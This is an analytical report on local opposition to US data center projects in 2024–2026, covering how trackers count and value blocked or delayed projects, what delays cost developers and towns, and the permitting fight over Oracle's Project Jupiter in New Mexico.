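Announced budgets are hard to compare with values calculated from a project's power capacity. At $12 million per MW, a 200 MW project is valued at $2.4 billion, which is close to JLL's estimate for the building and its basic systems. If the developer had announced a budget that included the tenant's servers, the same project could be listed at over $7 billion. Gutierrez warns that only some budgets include land, power plants or computing equipment, and advises readers to treat the values as a guide to relative size.

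Individual cases show how far the values can stray from what opponents actually stopped:

- In Warrenton, Virginia, the only disclosed figure for Amazon's data center was $39 million for the land. Relae used the floor area of 220,000 square feet instead, which comes to $385 million.
- In East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, Relae valued a project at its original 1.7 million square feet, or about $3 billion. A version with 1.5 million square feet later moved forward, so the project had lost about 12% of its floor area.
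- In Arizona, the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion campus. Relae counts all of it and makes no deduction for another project that Tract later pursued elsewhere in the Phoenix area.

Even a perfectly accurate budget would not measure the developer's loss.

### What do "blocked" and "delayed" include?

The first national total, in Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, consisted of $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion (72%) in delayed ones over about two years. The headline totals for 2025 and 2026 combine the two categories, and the press often describes the whole amount as blocked. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) did so for the second quarter of 2026, as The Next Web had for the first. If the original split still held, only about $19 billion of the $68 billion would belong to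 blocked projects, but there is no particular reason to think it did.

Heatmap Pro counted 25 cancelled projects in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. Data Center Watch, which counts both blocked and delayed projects, found 48 and 75 in the same periods. If its list includes every cancellation Heatmap Pro found, about half of the 2025 projects would have been cancelled but little more than a quarter of the early 2026 ones, and most of the growth would have come from delays.

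A delayed project may still open. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after residents voted against it, Fortune reported. Amazon pulled out of Project Blue in Tucson while the city was considering it, but the project went ahead under the county's authority. Relae keeps it on the list as "withdrawn and revised". Relae's web page, Carbon Direct's *Why AI data centers are being blocked*, counts all 46 projects as "cancelled", although the July report classes 14 of them as stalled. The press release from Carbon Direct (2026) uses the more careful wording "delayed or canceled".

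The same project can also have setbacks in several quarters. In San Marcos, the planning commission turned down the data center in March 2025, and a council vote in August fell short of the required supermajority. The developer came back with stricter limits on water use, but the council rejected the revised plan in February 2026. Relae's July list counts the project once, while a tracker that counted every setback by quarter could count it three times. Adding Data Center Watch's two quarterly totals to get 120 projects and $198 billion for the first half of 2026 therefore risks counting some projects twice.

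Some of these projects would have failed anyway. Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) found four US projects cancelled and four more unlikely to go ahead in the first six weeks of 2026. None had yet received any investment in physical infrastructure, and developers at that stage may have no tenant and no firm power supply. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), the data firm Sightline Climate reported in February that up to 11 GW of the capacity due worldwide in 2026 had been announced but showed no sign of construction, and that up to half of the year's projects could be late for various reasons. None of the three trackers excludes projects that would have failed for lack of a customer or a grid connection.

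Other errors make the totals too low. The 11 projects that Relae lists without a value add nothing to its dollar total, and its 8.2 GW figure covers only the 15 of 46 projects that disclosed their capacity. All the trackers can miss a small dispute that only a local paper covered, or a developer that gave up on a county before applying. It is hard to say whether the errors offset each other. The number of cancellations is probably the most reliable figure, because cancellations are easier to verify than delays and counting them doesn't require estimating budgets.

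### Did one quarter match all of 2025?

The first quarter of 2026 had 56% more blocked or delayed projects than all of 2025, but they were worth 17% less in total. Data Center Watch described the quarter as "roughly matching the scale of all of 2025", which is right for dollars but not for the number of projects. The Next Web repeated this as a claim about the number of projects, while the headline of Rogelberg's article said that setbacks had already exceeded those of 2025.

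This happened because one quarter accounted for 63% of the value of projects blocked or delayed in 2025. According to Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE*, opposition blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion between late March and June. The table's figures for the rest of 2025 are the annual totals minus that quarter's figures, assuming that Data Center Watch did not later revise the quarter's figures.

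| Period | Projects | Value, $ billion | Average per project, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 20 | 98 | 4.9 |
| Rest of 2025 | 28 | 58 | 2.1 |
| All of 2025 | 48 | 156 | 3.3 |
| January–March 2026 | 75 | 130 | 1.7 |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | 68 | 1.5 |

Without those 20 projects, opposition disrupted more than twice as much investment in the first quarter of 2026 as in the other nine months of 2025 combined, and over six times as many projects as in an average quarter that year. Data Center Watch may have become better at finding disputes as they attracted more attention, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold increase, especially since the cancellations Heatmap Pro tracks also sped up. The projects affected in early 2026 were also smaller on average.

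### Why did the total fall in the second quarter?

The number of blocked or delayed projects fell by 40% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and their value fell by 48%. Opposition did not clearly weaken, since the number of moratoriums kept rising.

One possible explanation is that some developers paused to see which state bills would pass. Legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and many legislatures finish their work by early summer. Developers may also have started to avoid the most hostile places, or to announce projects later.

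The fall could also come from how Data Center Watch counts projects. According to TechSpot, the 45 projects were more than half of the large developments that the group "began tracking during the period". If the quarterly count includes only newly tracked projects, a project that stalled in February and was still stuck in May would appear in the first quarter but not the second. The fall would then mean fewer new disputes, but the number of stuck projects could still have grown. This seems at least as likely as a real improvement for developers, but the published totals aren't detailed enough to show which explanation is correct.

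Heatmap Pro's count of 99 contested projects out of 770 is a better guide to how common opposition is than Data Center Watch's "more than half" figure. TechSpot concludes from the Data Center Watch figure that resistance affects a large share of proposed data centers, but that follows only if the tracked projects are a representative sample. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition groups targeted 30 projects, and Data Center Watch reported that 66% of the protested projects it tracked were blocked or delayed. If it still selects projects because people are protesting them, the "more than half" figure measures how often protests succeed, or at least how often blocks or delays follow them.

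### What did Relae find in the third quarter?

Relae's count for July through September is the newest of the three. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that opponents stopped 16 projects, compared with seven in the same quarter of 2025. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts their value at $64 billion and describes how each project ended. The table compares these outcomes with those on Relae's July list.

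| Outcome | January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer withdrew | 20 | 5 |
| Government formally denied the project | 7 | 7 |
| Government banned data centers through zoning | 3 | 4 |
| Stalled | 14 | – |
| Withdrawn and revised | 3 | – |

The first column adds up to 47, again one too many, but the change is large. Local governments denied or banned 11 projects in three months, compared with 10 in the previous 28 months on the list. Officials seem to have become more willing to refuse a data center outright, although sixteen cases are not many and some of the denials may have ended disputes that began much earlier.

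A refusal is often harder to reverse than a withdrawal. In Indianapolis, Google withdrew a proposal minutes before the council was due to vote, which allowed it to reapply after three months rather than the year required after a denial. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the supervisors voted 5–2 against letting the developer Balico withdraw, then 6–1 against the rezoning.

Relae and Data Center Watch count different projects, so their figures can't be combined to show a trend in either the number of projects or their value. Data Center Watch reported 75 projects worth $130 billion and then 45 worth $68 billion, while Relae reported 16 worth $64 billion. Relae's quarterly figure leaves out projects that are merely delayed, and its July list was limited to AI data centers, most of them large. Its 16 projects are worth $4 billion each on average, against $1.5 billion for Data Center Watch's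 45. Relae's count more than doubled from the same quarter of 2025, which is the only fair comparison.

Johnson also values all the projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million, which cannot be right because the third quarter alone came to $64 billion. The figure should almost certainly be $271 billion. Carbon Direct had already put the total at more than $170 billion by May 15, 2026. Adding the third quarter gives about $234 billion, which leaves some $37 billion for the six weeks between May 15 and the start of that quarter, and for any revisions.

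### How many groups oppose data centers?

Data Center Watch also counts the groups that organize against data centers. Its first report found 142 in 24 states. The number reached 188 by June 2025, 396 by the end of that year, and 833 by March 2026. It rose by only ten in the second quarter, to 843. Every state except Hawaii now has at least one group.

The number of groups rose by 437 in the first quarter but by only ten in the second, which is strange. During the first quarter, statewide and national organizations joined what had mostly been neighborhood disputes. Rogelberg reports that Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP backed a coalition of 500 groups. Part of the jump may reflect existing organizations taking up the issue. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, said in September that "new groups continue to emerge", so the second-quarter gain may be small partly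 because some older groups disbanded once their local disputes ended.

The number of opposition groups is a poor guide to how many projects opponents can stop. In Monroe County, Georgia, opponents of a $6 billion data center had no formal organization and campaigned through a Facebook group, a newspaper column, yard signs and meetings at a local restaurant. Several hundred people came to the August 2025 meeting where commissioners rejected the project 5–0.

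## What does a delay cost, and who pays?

Heatmap Pro calculated in October 2026 that developers had cancelled more than $260 billion worth of data centers that year amid local opposition. That figure is the projects' investment value, according to EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027*, and most of that money was never spent. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) still presents the total as evidence of "a much higher cost for developers" than people had understood.

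In one of the year's largest cancellations, Energy Storage Solutions gave up a $19.2 billion AI campus in Edgecombe County, North Carolina, after residents objected, investors grew worried and officials discussed a two-year moratorium. TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026) reports that the county commissioners then voted to return the company's deposit on the land. The company had presumably paid for plans and lawyers, but far less than the $19.2 billion planned for the campus.

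If a council blocks a $10 billion project on which the developer has spent $20 million, the developer can put the other $9.98 billion into a different site. If that takes a year, the real costs are:

- the money spent on the abandoned site
- profit that arrives a year late
- any rise in construction prices during the wait
- penalties for breaking promises to tenants or suppliers
- the falling value of any chips that sit unused.

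### What do companies lose on an abandoned site?

Compass and QTS, the developers of the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, spent tens of millions of dollars on the project before a court ruling ended it, according to Bisnow's *Developer Abandons Massive Virginia Data Center Plan After Court Ruling*. They had planned 1.7 GW of data centers. At JLL's average of $11.3 million per MW, the buildings alone would have cost about $19 billion, and even $99 million would be about half a percent of that.

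A developer that owns its land has more at stake, but it can usually recover much of the price. DigiCo, an Australian property trust, planned two adjacent data centers totaling 66 MW in Monterey Park, California, journalist Brandon How reported. It withdrew its application for one of them in April 2026, after the city council advised that approval was uncertain. DigiCo Infrastructure REIT's *DigiCo Withdraws LAX1 Development Application* (2026) gives the two sites a book value of $71 million. DigiCo's manager, HMC Capital, bought the site of the withdrawn project for $39 million in December 2024, according to CoStar. DigiCo wants to find another use for the land and get its capital back, so its eventual loss should be well below $71 million.

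Amazon paid much more, $427 million, for a 122-acre campus in Ashburn, Virginia, which it bought from George Washington University in early 2026. In October, it agreed to withdraw its plan for four data center buildings there. Potomac Local News' *Amazon drops data center plan for GW campus in Ashburn* (2026) reports that Amazon will give Loudoun County 25 acres worth about $65 million, plus $5 million for housing. Amazon will keep the other 97 acres and seek to rezone them for housing and other uses.

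The donated land is worth $2.6 million an acre at that valuation, while Amazon paid $3.5 million. If the rest of the campus is worth the same per acre, Amazon still has about $250 million of land and has lost about $180 million, including the gifts. The estimate is rough because land with permission for housing could sell for more or less. The loss is large for one site but small compared with the $220 billion Amazon expects to spend on capital projects in 2026, which is about $180 million every seven hours.

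### How do you calculate the cost of opening late?

Profit that arrives later is worth less, because its owner could have earned a return on the money in the meantime. The value today of a future sum is its present value, and the yearly rate used to convert one into the other is the discount rate. For a delay of T years at a discount rate of r:

**Loss = (B − R) × [1 − (1 + r)^−T] + added construction cost + penalties**

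B is the present value of the site's future operating profit, meaning its income minus running costs such as electricity. R is the spending still needed to finish the site. Without a delay, the project is worth B − R. A delay of T years postpones both the profit and the remaining spending, which reduces that value by the fraction in square brackets. At a discount rate of 10%, a one-year delay costs 9.1% of B − R.

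Take a 1 GW site with a B of $60 billion. If the developer has barely started and still has $48 billion to spend, B − R is $12 billion and a one-year delay costs about $1.1 billion. If it has only $10 billion left to spend, B − R is $50 billion and the same delay costs about $4.5 billion. The second delay costs about four times as much because the developer has already spent most of the money and must wait another year to earn anything from it.

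The second developer owes the $38 billion it has already spent whether or not the site opens on time. The delay hurts the developer because the profit that would repay this debt arrives a year late. The formula already includes the cost of waiting for that profit, so adding a year's interest on the $38 billion would count the same cost twice.

The formula also covers a project that never opens. As T grows, the fraction in square brackets approaches 1, so the loss approaches B − R, less what the developer can get for the land and equipment. For the site that had barely started, the loss is at most $12 billion, a quarter of its $48 billion budget. If the developer finds another site, it loses the cost of the delay plus the cost of repeating the surveys, design and legal work.

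### What does a gigawatt cost and earn in 2026?

The $48 billion in the example is close to current estimates. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, estimates that a 1 GW data center with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips would cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Up to 3,557 server racks, at about $9.1 million each, account for $32 billion of that, or more than two-thirds. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) uses $50 billion. In late 2025 the brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion for an older generation of chips, while Nvidia's figure was $50–60 billion, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

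Income is much harder to estimate. In spring 2026 Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that renting a gigawatt of compute cost roughly $10 billion a year. By August, in the podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he put it at $10–15 billion and rising. Eliahou Ontiveros and his coauthors, who also write for SemiAnalysis, assume $12 billion for an ordinary contract, but they report that large amounts of compute available within months can fetch up to $50 billion because it is so scarce.

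The table below applies the formula to a one-year delay of a $47 billion site at three levels of rent. It assumes running costs of $2 billion a year, including Foxconn's estimate of $1.3 billion for electricity. It also assumes that the chips earn income for five years and that the building is worth nothing afterwards, which makes B somewhat too low.

| Annual rent, $ billion | B, $ billion | Loss with $47 billion still to spend | Loss with $10 billion still to spend |
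|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 49 | $0.2 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 25 | 87 | $3.7 billion | $7.0 billion |
| 50 | 182 | $12.3 billion | $15.6 billion |

At a rent of $15 billion a year, the site barely covers its costs, so a delay before construction costs its owner very little. At $12 billion it would lose money, although that rent is for older chips, which also cost less to install. A cost model from the research group Epoch AI also suggests thin margins. In that model, the full yearly cost of a 1 GW site, including a return on the money invested, is $8.5 billion if the servers last as long as companies usually assume. If they last only three years, the cost is about $13 billion, more than the ordinary rent.

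An owner can't count on earning $50 billion a year for five years, because that price reflects a shortage that may not last. But an owner that is ready to open during the shortage could lose a great deal if a delay makes it miss the shortage. Suppose a site with $10 billion left to spend could earn $50 billion in its first year and $15 billion in each of the next four. If it opened a year later and earned $15 billion in each of its first five years, the delay would cost about $35 billion. The formula alone would leave out most of this loss, because it only accounts for the same profit arriving later.

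Local opposition rarely causes a loss of that kind, because a developer asking a council to rezone farmland is usually years from opening and unlikely to sell at today's emergency price. Most projects due to open in 2027 are already under way, and EconoTimes reports that the regulatory risk is greatest for those planned for 2028 or later. For these later projects, the column with $47 billion still to spend is the better guide, and the price of compute in 2028 matters more than the price now. If rents keep rising, a developer that opens late may earn more per year than planned.

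### How much do construction prices, penalties and idle chips add?

Construction costs have risen 21% since 2024, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures in CRE Daily. At JLL's average construction cost, the buildings for a 1 GW site would cost $11.3 billion. If costs kept rising by about 10% a year, a one-year delay would add roughly $1.1 billion. A developer that has fixed its prices with contractors would avoid some of this increase, but might have to pay the contractors for waiting.

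A delay can also benefit a developer that has not yet ordered its servers. The developer can install newer ones when the site opens and get more computing from the same grid connection. Patel says the chips going into data centers in 2026 deliver three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation.

A company that has already bought its chips doesn't have that option. The table's $3.6 billion estimate assumes that the chips still earn income for five years after a late opening. If they instead become obsolete on the original date, the company loses a year of income and the cost rises to about $10.9 billion. That figure already includes the chips' lost value, so adding a year's depreciation would count it twice.

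In practice, a hyperscaler would try to install the chips somewhere else, and the loss would be much smaller if it succeeded. Finding another site gets harder if many buildings are late at once. The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (2026) quotes Chris Bryant of Bloomberg, who warns that AI companies could end up with "too many chips and not enough operable server farms".

The penalty for a delay depends on the contract. A developer may owe its tenant compensation for each month a building is late, or the tenant may have the right to cancel the lease. Because the companies can disagree about whether opposition excuses a delay, Oracle issued a force majeure notice over Project Jupiter in New Mexico, formally claiming that events outside its control excused it from its obligations. Most of these contracts are private, so any general estimate of penalties would be a guess.

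### Who pays?

| Cost | Who pays first | Who else may pay |
|---|---|---|
| Work on an abandoned site | Developer, or a hyperscaler building for itself | Landowners who lose a sale |
| Late rent | Developer | Lenders, if the developer defaults |
| Higher construction prices | Developer | Tenant, if the lease allows a higher rent |
| Penalties | The company that promised the opening date | Its tenant or supplier, if the contract excuses the delay |
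| Idle chips | The hyperscaler or cloud company that bought them | Its customers |
| Missing compute | AI company | Its users, through higher prices or tighter limits |

Early in a project, the developer and its investors bear nearly all the cost. Compass belongs to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and Brookfield Infrastructure, so the Digital Gateway cost the pension plan a little money. Blackstone, which owns QTS, can easily absorb such a loss and is still investing in data centers elsewhere, according to The Next Web (2026). The more than one hundred landowners with agreements tied to the Digital Gateway have fewer options. They waited through months of litigation before the deal collapsed.

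Lenders face little risk until construction starts, because few lend large sums to a project without permits. After that, a long delay can leave a developer owing interest with no rent coming in. A large company can pay the interest from its other income, but a new one may have no other income. First-time developers are building almost half of the planned US capacity, according to The Week. If one of them defaults, its lenders could end up owning an unfinished building.

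A hyperscaler that rents usually pays nothing for a building until it opens, so a delay saves it rent but leaves it short of compute. Whether it loses money depends on what it would have done with the capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros and his coauthors estimate that Microsoft rents much of its capacity to OpenAI for about $14 billion per GW a year, but could earn over $100 billion by using the same gigawatt to sell access to OpenAI's models itself. The higher figure comes from simulations of busy servers at full list prices, so real income would probably be lower. Still, the potential income explains why Microsoft might care far more about a late building than the landlord does.

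AI companies also earn more from compute than they pay for it. Patel says Anthropic's annual revenue has reached as much as $50 billion per GW of the capacity it uses to serve customers. Company-wide averages are lower because companies also use compute for research and training. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* divided each company's annualized revenue in April 2026 by its compute and got about $21 billion per GW for Anthropic and $13 billion for OpenAI. These averages are probably too high, since the compute figures are from 2025 and both companies were growing quickly.

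None of this revenue should be added to the landlord's lost rent, because the AI company would have paid the rent out of it. If Anthropic went without a gigawatt for a year, and the average above applied, it would lose $21 billion in revenue but save perhaps $12 billion in rent. It could instead rent a replacement at the emergency price. The owners of data centers that are already open would then collect the extra money, so part of Anthropic's loss would be their profit.

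### What have companies told investors?

Microsoft began warning investors about local opposition in October 2025. In its filing for that quarter, it said "community opposition, local moratoriums and hyper-local dissent" could delay construction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Warns Investors About Local Opposition to Data Centers* (2025). In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft added state moratoriums and "increasingly coordinated opposition", and noted the influence of elected officials and advocacy groups. It warned of delays, higher costs and fewer places to build, but gave no dollar figure for any of them.

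This is better evidence that Microsoft takes the problem seriously than that it has lost much money. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and Microsoft warns of shortages of power, chips and skilled workers on the same pages. When Hood commented in October on late third-party capacity, she did not separate local opposition from other causes.

A company is unlikely to publish a total for what opposition has cost it. Accounting rules require it to record a loss when its land or equipment is worth less than its book value, but not when profit arrives later than planned. Even a recorded loss may be too small to appear separately in the accounts of a company the size of Amazon.

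1News' *Amazon takes $45m hit, abandons planned West Auckland data centre* (2026) reports that Amazon's New Zealand subsidiary wrote off NZ$44.9 million in 2025, about 42% of the land's book value, after deciding not to develop a site, reportedly in West Auckland. It valued what remained at NZ$62.7 million. The loss is visible only because the subsidiary files its own accounts. The subsidiary does not blame local opposition in those accounts, so this case shows how a company records an abandoned site rather than what opponents can cost it.

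Lichtenberg writes that blocked projects represent 8% to 20% of a year's capital spending, but that range is not an estimate of the hyperscalers' losses. Although he doesn't show the calculation, $64 billion and $156 billion, two of Data Center Watch's totals, are 8% and 20% of the $785 billion that Moody's projected the hyperscalers would spend in 2026. If the range comes from those figures, it compares the full budgets of blocked and delayed projects, many of them planned by other developers, with one year of the hyperscalers' spending. The share of that spending they lost would be far smaller.

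The same article gives a better idea of what the hyperscalers have at risk. They had borrowed around $240 billion since September 2025, and the three largest had $209 billion in lease obligations. They must pay interest on the borrowed money even if the buildings it was meant to fund open late.

### What does the town lose and gain?

A town that refuses a data center gives up tax revenue, which in a few places is a large sum. *Amazon abandons $427 million GW campus data center plan* (Hong, 2026) reports that data centers paid Loudoun County about $1.2 billion in property taxes in fiscal 2026, equal to 39% of its budget. The county has about 56.5 million square feet of data centers, so each square foot brings in around $21 a year. At that rate, the 800,000 square feet Amazon planned in Ashburn would have brought in about $17 million a year. The land and housing money Amazon is giving the county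 are worth about four years of that revenue, and whatever replaces the planned data centers will also pay some tax.

Most towns would lose less tax revenue than Loudoun's figures imply. Much of a data center's value is in its servers, and the tax a town collects on them depends on state law and any tax break the town has offered. Epoch AI assumes no sales tax in its cost model because most states exempt data center equipment, and it allows for discounts on property tax. A town that had offered a large discount to attract a project would lose only the tax still owed after the discount.

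Data centers create few permanent jobs for the money invested. Amazon has invested more than $63 billion in Loudoun since 2011 and has more than 3,400 employees there, or about one for every $18.5 million. At the same ratio, a $10 billion campus would employ about 540 people. These figures leave out contractors and construction workers, who may outnumber the permanent staff for a year or two, but many would then move on to the next site.

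On the other side, the largest cost with a dollar figure is electricity. PJM, the largest US wholesale power market, holds auctions to pay power plant owners for committing to be available in a future year, and customers cover those payments through their bills. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, according to The Primer Desk, an unsigned research site. PJM serves about 67 million people, so this is roughly $94 per person, although businesses pay part of it.

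A town avoids very little of this cost by refusing one project. If the developer builds elsewhere in PJM, residents still pay higher bills but receive none of the tax revenue. They benefit only if the refusal reduces total new demand or moves the project to another grid. They would avoid more of the cost of a new local power line, but only if the utility would have charged them for it.

Who pays for that equipment is in dispute. Virginia and Oregon have created separate electricity rates for very large customers, and the industry's trade group says its members support paying their full cost of service, according to S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that paying an electricity bill is not the same as covering the upgrades a data center requires. If she is right, refusing a data center saves other customers more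 than the companies' promises suggest.

Water use and noise are more local, so refusing a project spares its neighbors, but the harm is much harder to estimate. An amount of water that is trivial in a wet county could be a serious loss in one that is already short. Noise matters most to the closest homes, and a Sierra Club official in Virginia complained to S&P Global of projects 50 feet from someone's house. Local officials have often signed nondisclosure agreements with the developer, and Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, which campaigns for tighter rules in Virginia, says these agreements keep figures on energy and water from the public. A council may know how much tax a project would pay but have no reliable estimate of how much water it would use.

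## What happened at three large projects that residents fought?

Residents have fought three of the largest planned AI campuses in the country, each big enough to use more than 1 GW. At Project Jupiter in New Mexico, they challenged the power supply during construction. In Saline Township, Michigan, they persuaded the township board to refuse the rezoning. At the Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia, they sued after the county approved it.

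### Project Jupiter, New Mexico

Project Jupiter covers 1,400 acres in Santa Teresa, in Doña Ana County. Stack Infrastructure, a developer owned by Blue Owl, is building it for its main tenant, Oracle. Oracle will own the chips, and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the campus could have the computing power of 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028.

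The $165 billion price comes from the industrial revenue bonds that county officials agreed in 2025 to back, as News From The States reported. These bonds give the project a tax break, and the company, not the county, has to repay them. The $165 billion is a ceiling on what the project may spend over decades, and nobody has raised that much. Banks have agreed to lend $18 billion, according to a Reuters story on KSL, *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center*. By October 2026, Oracle had also awarded more than $994 million in contracts in New Mexico, according to *Oracle awards nearly $1 billion in contracts to New Mexico businesses* (Lopez, 2026).

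Oracle (2026) said in March that it wanted the campus to generate its own electricity so that residents' bills would not be affected. On November 17, 2025, Acoma LLC asked the New Mexico Environment Department for permits to build two gas-fired plants, East and West. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, follows the applications through the state's files.

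Under federal rules, a new plant of this kind is a major source of pollution if it could emit 250 tons or more a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. A major source needs a stricter permit, which usually takes longer to get. A developer can avoid needing that permit by accepting a binding cap below 250 tons, and Acoma requested such a cap for each plant.

| Plant | Possible nitrogen oxides, tons a year | Requested cap, tons a year | Margin below 250 tons |
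|---|---|---|---|
| East | 521 | 248.90 | 1.10 tons |
| West | 388 | 249.97 | 0.03 tons, or 60 pounds |

In December 2025 the department told Acoma that the applications were incomplete because the caps were too close to the threshold to enforce. The plan also relied on the state treating the plants as separate sources, even though both would serve the same campus. Together, the two plants could have emitted 499 tons a year under the caps, about twice the threshold.

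The department accepted the applications as complete on January 22, 2026, and aimed to decide by April 22. Acoma had still not secured the turbines. The West plant was to have 34 from two manufacturers, "depending on availability for purchase". Buyers were then waiting years for turbines, so even a quick permit might not have brought power soon.

On March 23 the department moved its target date to July 21 and ordered a public hearing, which several state lawmakers had requested. It cited the roughly 7,155 public comments it had received and the applicant's plan to change the applications. The developers withdrew both applications on April 27.

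**The switch to fuel cells.** On the same day, they applied to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy instead. These make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction rather than by burning it, so they produce very little nitrogen oxide. The new plan would emit about 37 tons a year, 93% less than the two earlier caps combined. It would also use less water, according to Oracle (2026).

Eight weeks earlier, Oracle had defended the turbines when it wrote to the department in support of the original permits. By July, Julia Robin, who heads infrastructure planning at Oracle's cloud business, was answering residents who asked why they should believe a company whose story had changed. In *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan*, she called that "a fair question" (Robin, 2026).

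The campus's fuel cells would need up to 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, which is equivalent to about 4.9 GW. If they turn half of that energy into electricity, the campus would have about 2.4 GW of power. All the gas was to arrive through Green Chile, a new 17-mile pipeline. The pipeline would cost $60 million, less than 0.04% of the $165 billion, but the campus cannot run at full size without it.

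Transwestern, a unit of the pipeline company Energy Transfer, had a contract to put the pipeline in service by August 15, 2026. On January 29 it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for fast-track approval, which lets a company avoid a full review unless somebody protests and the two sides fail to settle within 30 days.

On March 20 the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land, which New Mexico manages to earn money for schools and other public institutions. On April 13 FERC's staff protested because the state's historic preservation office had not cleared the project. Transwestern could not get that clearance in time, and on May 15 FERC opened a full review and demanded a study of routes that avoid state land. Transwestern replied that no workable alternative existed.

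Land Commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard refused the route again on July 15, citing "minimal revenue and environmental concerns", according to *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again* (D'Ammassa, 2026). She was the Democratic nominee for lieutenant governor, so she may have had political reasons to side with opponents. But her job is to earn money from trust land, and a short pipeline brings in little rent. Her term expires at the end of the year, and her successor could decide differently.

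Her refusal may also cause only a delay. A pipeline company with a federal certificate can use eminent domain, the power to take land in return for compensation. In *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that this power extends to land a state owns.

**When will the gas arrive?** *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in August Transwestern postponed gas delivery by five and a half months, to February 1, 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had already concluded in June that the campus would not have its first power until 2029. Also in June, Oracle told investors that it would deliver capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027. If SemiAnalysis is right, the campus will open at least 18 months late, and possibly almost three years.

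The SemiAnalysis date looks somewhat pessimistic because by early October FERC had prepared an environmental assessment, which is shorter than the environmental impact statement that large or contested projects often need. Attorney General Raúl Torrez called the assessment inadequate because it left out the data center's own emissions (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*). If FERC or a court agrees with him, the review could start over in a longer form, which would make 2029 realistic. If not, the certificate could come much sooner, though February still leaves very little time for construction.

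As an alternative to the pipeline, Oracle is considering bringing in gas by truck, as it has done for over a year at a data center in Salt Lake City, according to Gentin (2026), in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*. A tanker of liquefied gas carries roughly 800 dekatherms, so the full campus would need about 500 deliveries a day, or one every three minutes. The first 100 MW would need about 20 a day. Trucks could supply the first part of the campus but not all of it, and the fuel cells would still need their air permit.

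By early June, the New Mexico Environment Department had accepted the air quality permit application for Project Jupiter's fuel cells as complete. In July it scheduled a public hearing for October, ahead of a November 23 deadline for its decision (Bowling, 2026, *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit*). Oracle accused opponents of stalling. The department then moved the hearing up to September at the developers' request (Bowling, 2026, *Hearing for Project Jupiter data center's air quality permit application rescheduled*).

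The September hearing never happened because the New Mexico Supreme Court put the permit case on hold, for seven weeks at most, while it considered challenges to the project. On September 1 the court unanimously refused to let part of the case resume (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico's top court denies Project Jupiter request*). On September 17 it rejected two challenges and let the permitting continue (KSFR, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*). An environmental group had brought at least one of them (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

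*Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (Searchlight New Mexico, 2026) reported that the November deadline looked unrealistic by the end of October, but neither the department nor the hearing officer would formally say so. In early November the state and the developers both asked to postpone the hearing. The developers had not sought more time for the permit before (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*). Crews had finished some of the buildings, but these had no power. Work on the power plant had not begun by mid-October because the developers were waiting for the permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*).

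### Who pays if Project Jupiter opens late?

On September 24, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice to Blue Owl's development company. Oracle wanted to keep the lease but postpone its payments if the campus did not open in 2028 as planned, according to a Reuters summary published by KSL. Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether the notice would free Oracle from paying.

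The 2028 date could be consistent with Oracle's guidance of early 2027, since a campus this large opens in stages. Oracle told Reuters that it was "reimagining" the power plan and that the project "remains on our planned schedule." Blue Owl said the notice did not change anyone's financial commitments.

Tenants rarely pay rent before a building opens, so Oracle would need the notice only if its lease could require payment earlier, for instance once the developer finished the buildings, even if they had no electricity. The lease's terms are private, but the notice suggests Oracle saw some risk of paying for space it could not use.

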